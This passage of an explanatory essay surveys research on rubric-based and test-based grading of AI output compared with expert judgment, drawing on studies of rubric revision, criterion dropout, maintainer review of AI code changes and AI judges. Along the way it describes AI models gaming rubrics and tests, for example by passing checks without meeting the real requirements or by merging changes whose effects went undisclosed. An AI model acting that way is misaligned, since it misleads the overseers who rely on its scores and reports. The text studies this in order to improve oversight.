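An overseer can look for missing criteria before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a bad answer that met every criterion in a rubric. A second model confirmed that the answer had a serious fault, and a third revised the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that asked only for the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass.

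Writing the bad answer was essential, since accuracy was only 71.7% when a model just described possible faults. The revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons of models trained on different rubrics. The method can find a missing criterion only if one of the models can identify the fault, so it would add relining to the pipe rubric only if a model could identify relining as an option.

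Another approach makes the target less predictable. A generator that opens every answer with a tidy summary can earn credit for "well organized" on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which kept their scores comparable.

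They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tested it with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Late in training, between steps 400 and 600, the model averaged 28.2% on difficult HealthBench questions with the full rubric and 30.1% with about half the criteria dropped. On science questions, it averaged 50.4% with the full rubric and 57.4% with criteria dropped. The peak scores were much closer, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. Dropping criteria therefore mostly slowed the later decline, and an overseer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from it. Results for smaller models were mixed, and each setting had only one run.

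Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward tidy organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together in only one step in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes them all in half the steps, and this raised the stronger judge's scores further at every model size. Averaged over many steps, dropout leaves the relative value of the criteria unchanged, and it can't add a criterion that is missing from the checklist.

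Adaptive rubrics change in response to the generator's mistakes. In MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon cap the credit for each criterion at the lowest of three scores, which measure whether the answer meets the requirement, contains the required content and supports it. After each stage of training, they give more weight to the kinds of criteria the generator fails most often and clarify ambiguous wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location."

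MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the difficult HealthBench questions to 13.0%, compared with 10.6% for ordinary GRPO and 8.8% for the untrained model. On yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, it beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 points, depending on the model. But changing the training algorithm achieved much of the same gain. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, reached 13.3% on the same HealthBench questions and came within two points of MetaRubric on the research questions for all three models.

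Fan and Yoon also trained a new Qwen3-4B model using the final version of the rubric throughout. It scored only 9.0% on the HealthBench questions. They suggest that a requirement helps most when it addresses the mistakes the generator is currently making, although each result comes from a single run. Their revisions must preserve the meaning of the original criteria, so the method can clarify a physician's requirements but can't add ones the physician forgot.

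## Do itemized checks agree with expert judgment of whole pieces of work?

An engineer might reject a pipe report that meets every criterion on its checklist. The checklist may have omitted something important, or two parts of the report may look fine separately but conflict with each other. The engineer may also be stricter than a colleague who would have accepted the report. A longer checklist would fix only the first problem.

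Software is a good place to study such disagreements because programmers already use both kinds of judgment. Automated tests are yes-or-no checks on what a program does. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, then decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project's code.

### Requirements that the tests left out

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares tests with human review. METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent never saw the maintainers' tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of attempts (95% interval of about 19% to 57%).

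The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. None was ready to merge without more work, including the four that had passed the tests:

| Problem | Passed the tests (4) | Failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting and similar issues | 3 | 8 |
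| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

The tests were fairly good at detecting whether the core functionality worked, but they revealed little about anything else. In one task, the agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The function passed the maintainers' 26 tests and worked like the human version. But the agent didn't use a suitable function already in the project, and it didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes. The average for changes that passed the tests was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do the tasks from scratch.

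The researchers call their review holistic, but it was also a checklist, because a change was ready to merge only if it had none of the five problems. Most of the disagreement therefore came from requirements that the tests didn't cover, and a longer list could include tests, documentation and formatting. But the last of the five was whether anything else would prevent a merge, which is an open-ended judgment in the form of a yes-or-no question.

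Only four of the reviewed changes had passed the tests, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. The study therefore shows what tests can miss but gives only a rough idea of how often.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to address 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score models. 265 of the changes had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The researchers didn't tell the maintainers who had written which change.

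The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for the scikit-learn project to 43.1 for pytest.

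Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. Inconsistency among experts might therefore account for about 11 points, or just under a third of that gap. This is only an estimate, because the projects' standards may have changed since they merged the human changes, and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks.

METR also asked maintainers how close each change was to being mergeable, a measure that depends less on taste. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way there. The models' scores on this measure were still only about half their test scores, so strictness about finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

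The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Tests usually don't include these requirements. Others solved the issue but broke code elsewhere, which a reviewer can't see by looking at the new code alone. Some didn't properly solve the issue, so the tests had failed to detect a fault in what they were supposed to check.

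Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted only slightly more of its changes because many of the additional changes that passed had poor code quality.

The study doesn't show that models can't meet maintainers' standards. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

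The tests can also be wrong. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says OpenAI dropped the benchmark because some tests were flawed and models had seen benchmark material in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

Newer models also often pass individual tests without completing the whole assignment. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that simulates a software company. Its 101 assignments have requirements scattered among simulated colleagues, who sometimes contradict each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

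Simple arithmetic may explain some of that difference. If an assignment had six independent tests and a model had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six only 6% of the time. A low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that the tests missed anything.

### When the expert's verdict is wrong

Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured the speed of 30 changes that AI agents had written to make software faster and maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the intended improvement on the main workload, while nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Additional tests showed that 14 of the 30 changed what the software did in ways their descriptions didn't mention.

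In these cases, a narrow check would have improved the overall judgment. Measuring the speed before and after the change shows whether the code runs faster, while a maintainer who only reads the code can easily believe mistakenly that it will. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the changes also passed on the old code, so passing them wasn't evidence of an improvement.

A rejection can be equally misleading. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which only 35.7% of rejected changes by AI agents reflected a clear failure by the agent. It also reports that changes were commonly rejected because another change had already solved the same issue, a reason unrelated to quality. An overseer who used merge decisions as a reward would penalize the agent for good work that arrived too late.

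### Looking at one passage or the whole report

In the code studies, someone had to work out after the fact what was wrong with each change. *Time to REFLECT* instead took reports and work records from AI research agents and had a model add one fault to each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked the results. An AI judge then scored both versions, and succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

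The best of 14 judges succeeded on 45.7% of faults in reasoning, 54.5% of faults in the use of tools such as search, and 47.5% of faults in final reports. Because a tie counted as a failure, these figures don't mean that the judges usually preferred the faulty version. The table shows how three of the judges did when they read whole reports:

| Planted fault | GPT-5.3-codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
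|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or off-topic content | 39.7% | 39.7% | 29.3% |
| Unsupported or invented claims | 51.8% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| Unclear writing | 43.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Incoherence | 55.2% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
| All reports | 47.5% | 38.0% | 35.0% |

Detection rates varied widely with the kind of fault, which an overall rate wouldn't show. In the records of tool use, GPT-5.4 detected 10 of 11 cases in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool, but only 20 of 54 in which the agent's sources didn't support what it had written.

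The researchers also had judges score a single step of the reasoning or a single passage of the report:

| Judge | Whole reasoning record | One step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Every judge did better with the smaller unit, which is the best evidence here that itemizing helps. But the researchers knew where the fault was and showed the judge that part. An official wouldn't know which passage of a pipe report to check, and would have to score every passage and combine the results. False alarms about sound passages could then hide the one correct warning.

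Each format also missed different faults. Judges were better at noticing repetitive searches, missing evidence and unclear writing when they saw one step or passage. They were better at noticing drift from the topic when they read the whole report, and shallow reflection when they read the whole reasoning record. A paragraph about the history of the town's pipes may be accurate and well written, but a judge needs the rest of the report to see that it doesn't help the council decide. Similarly, when a story puts true events in a false order, the fault isn't in any single claim.

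Judges also found incomplete coverage more easily in single passages, even though omissions are a known weakness of claim checking. This is probably because the researchers created each omission by rewriting a passage that had covered the subject, so the judge scored one version with the material and one without it. If no version of the pipe report mentioned relining, there would be no such passage to score.

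### Do judges agree more about the parts?

The two annotators who checked the planted faults agreed closely, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their question was narrow, since they saw the changed words highlighted and a definition of the fault. Two people asked whether a whole report is good would probably agree less, but without a matching figure for whole reports, we can't tell how much the itemizing helped.

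Judges can also agree less about the parts than about the total. In *AsymmetryZero*, Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) had two juries of AI models, one of five large models and one of five small ones, apply the same criteria to the same work. On average, the juries' majority verdicts matched on 83.7% of the criteria. The small models split three to two on about 30% of the criteria, compared with about 9% for the large ones.

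Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers added up the criteria for each task. This can happen when a jury wrongly accepts one criterion and wrongly rejects another of similar weight. Looram and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells evaluations, conclude that small juries may be adequate for monitoring total scores but not for checking individual criteria. An official deciding what to fix in a pipe report needs correct verdicts on the individual criteria.

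### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

An overseer who uses verdicts for training might choose the judge whose verdicts best match reference labels. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is a good rule. They trained two small generators on medical and scientific questions, using several kinds of judge that applied each rubric differently. For example, a judge could answer true or false for each criterion, or give a rating from 0 to 10. A stronger model then scored the trained generators' answers.

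| Change to the judging | Accuracy of the verdicts | Score of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings instead of true or false, larger judge | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | Higher in 7 of 8 comparisons |
| Ratings instead of true or false, smaller judge | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | Higher in 3 of 8 comparisons |
| All criteria at once instead of separately | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Higher in 6 of 16 comparisons |

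With ratings, the larger judge became less accurate but trained better generators. The smaller judge mostly became more accurate, but its generators usually did worse. Accuracy and usefulness went together in the last row, where judging all the criteria at once tended to reduce both. They also went together when the researchers varied whether and when the judge explained its verdict. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it produced the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings and the best generators in 12 of 16 comparisons.

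Ratings can be more useful than true-or-false checks even when they are less accurate, partly because GRPO gets no training signal when all the rewards in a group are equal. If all eight pipe reports mention relining, they all get "true", but ratings can separate a passing mention from a full cost estimate. Ratings reduced the number of tied rewards in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' settings.

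The benefits were small. With the larger judge, the largest gain from ratings was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of research questions. The study also used no expert judgment. Three AI models voted on the reference labels, and another used rubrics to score the final answers. Models trained on rubrics can score higher on them while their answers get worse overall, so we can't tell from these results whether an expert would prefer the trained generators' answers.

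The judges were also useful without training. When they picked the best of four answers, the average score was 7.8 points higher than for a single answer, and when they picked from 40, the gain was 17.2 points. This test has the same limitation, because the final score again came from a rubric.

### Professionals comparing finished work

Some evaluations ask professionals to compare finished work instead of using checklists. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) based its tasks on real work in 44 occupations, supplied by people with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Gizmodo, professionals in the same field compared the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. They judged each piece better than, as good as or worse than the other.

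In the first results, covering 220 tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74%, and several others passed 50%. These rates are more informative than an ordinary win rate between two models because a professional's work provides a standard. But like other comparisons, they don't show how bad the AI's work was when it lost.

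Attractive formatting may also have influenced the professionals. The Decoder reports that in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of the time when the work was plain text, 46% when it was a PDF and 48% when it was a set of slides. However, the tasks that called for slides may have suited the model better.

OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models (EconoTimes, 2026). The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it on an adapted version of GDPval, where it scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the older model would win about 56% of comparisons between the two.

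GPT-6 Astra did better on GDP.pdf, a checklist-graded test of reasoning about professional documents. It met every criterion in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two kinds of evaluation therefore rank the models in opposite orders, but the tasks also differ, so the evaluation format may not be the reason. GPT-6 Astra may also have put less work into each task on the adapted GDPval, where it took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45.

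### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An overseer can find out why a checklist and an expert disagree by asking a second expert. Suppose an engineer rejects 40 of 100 pipe reports that passed the checklist. A second engineer, who doesn't know the first one's verdicts, reads those 40 and accepts 12. The engineers may disagree about these 12 because one cares more about cost and the other about reliability. The town has to decide what it wants before adding criteria will help.

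For the other 28, the engineers can write each fault as a yes-or-no question and give it to a verifier along with the relevant passage. If the verifier then finds 20 of the faults, the checklist was missing those questions. If it finds the remaining eight only when it sees the whole report, those faults come from how the parts fit together. For example, the cost estimate and the timetable may be based on different lengths of pipe. The overseer then needs a judge who reads the whole report, or a question about whether the two lengths match.

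The second engineer should also read some of the 60 reports that the first one accepted, mixed in with the rejected ones. Otherwise the overseer would treat every acceptance as correct and could miss the equivalent of a performance fix that makes the software slower.
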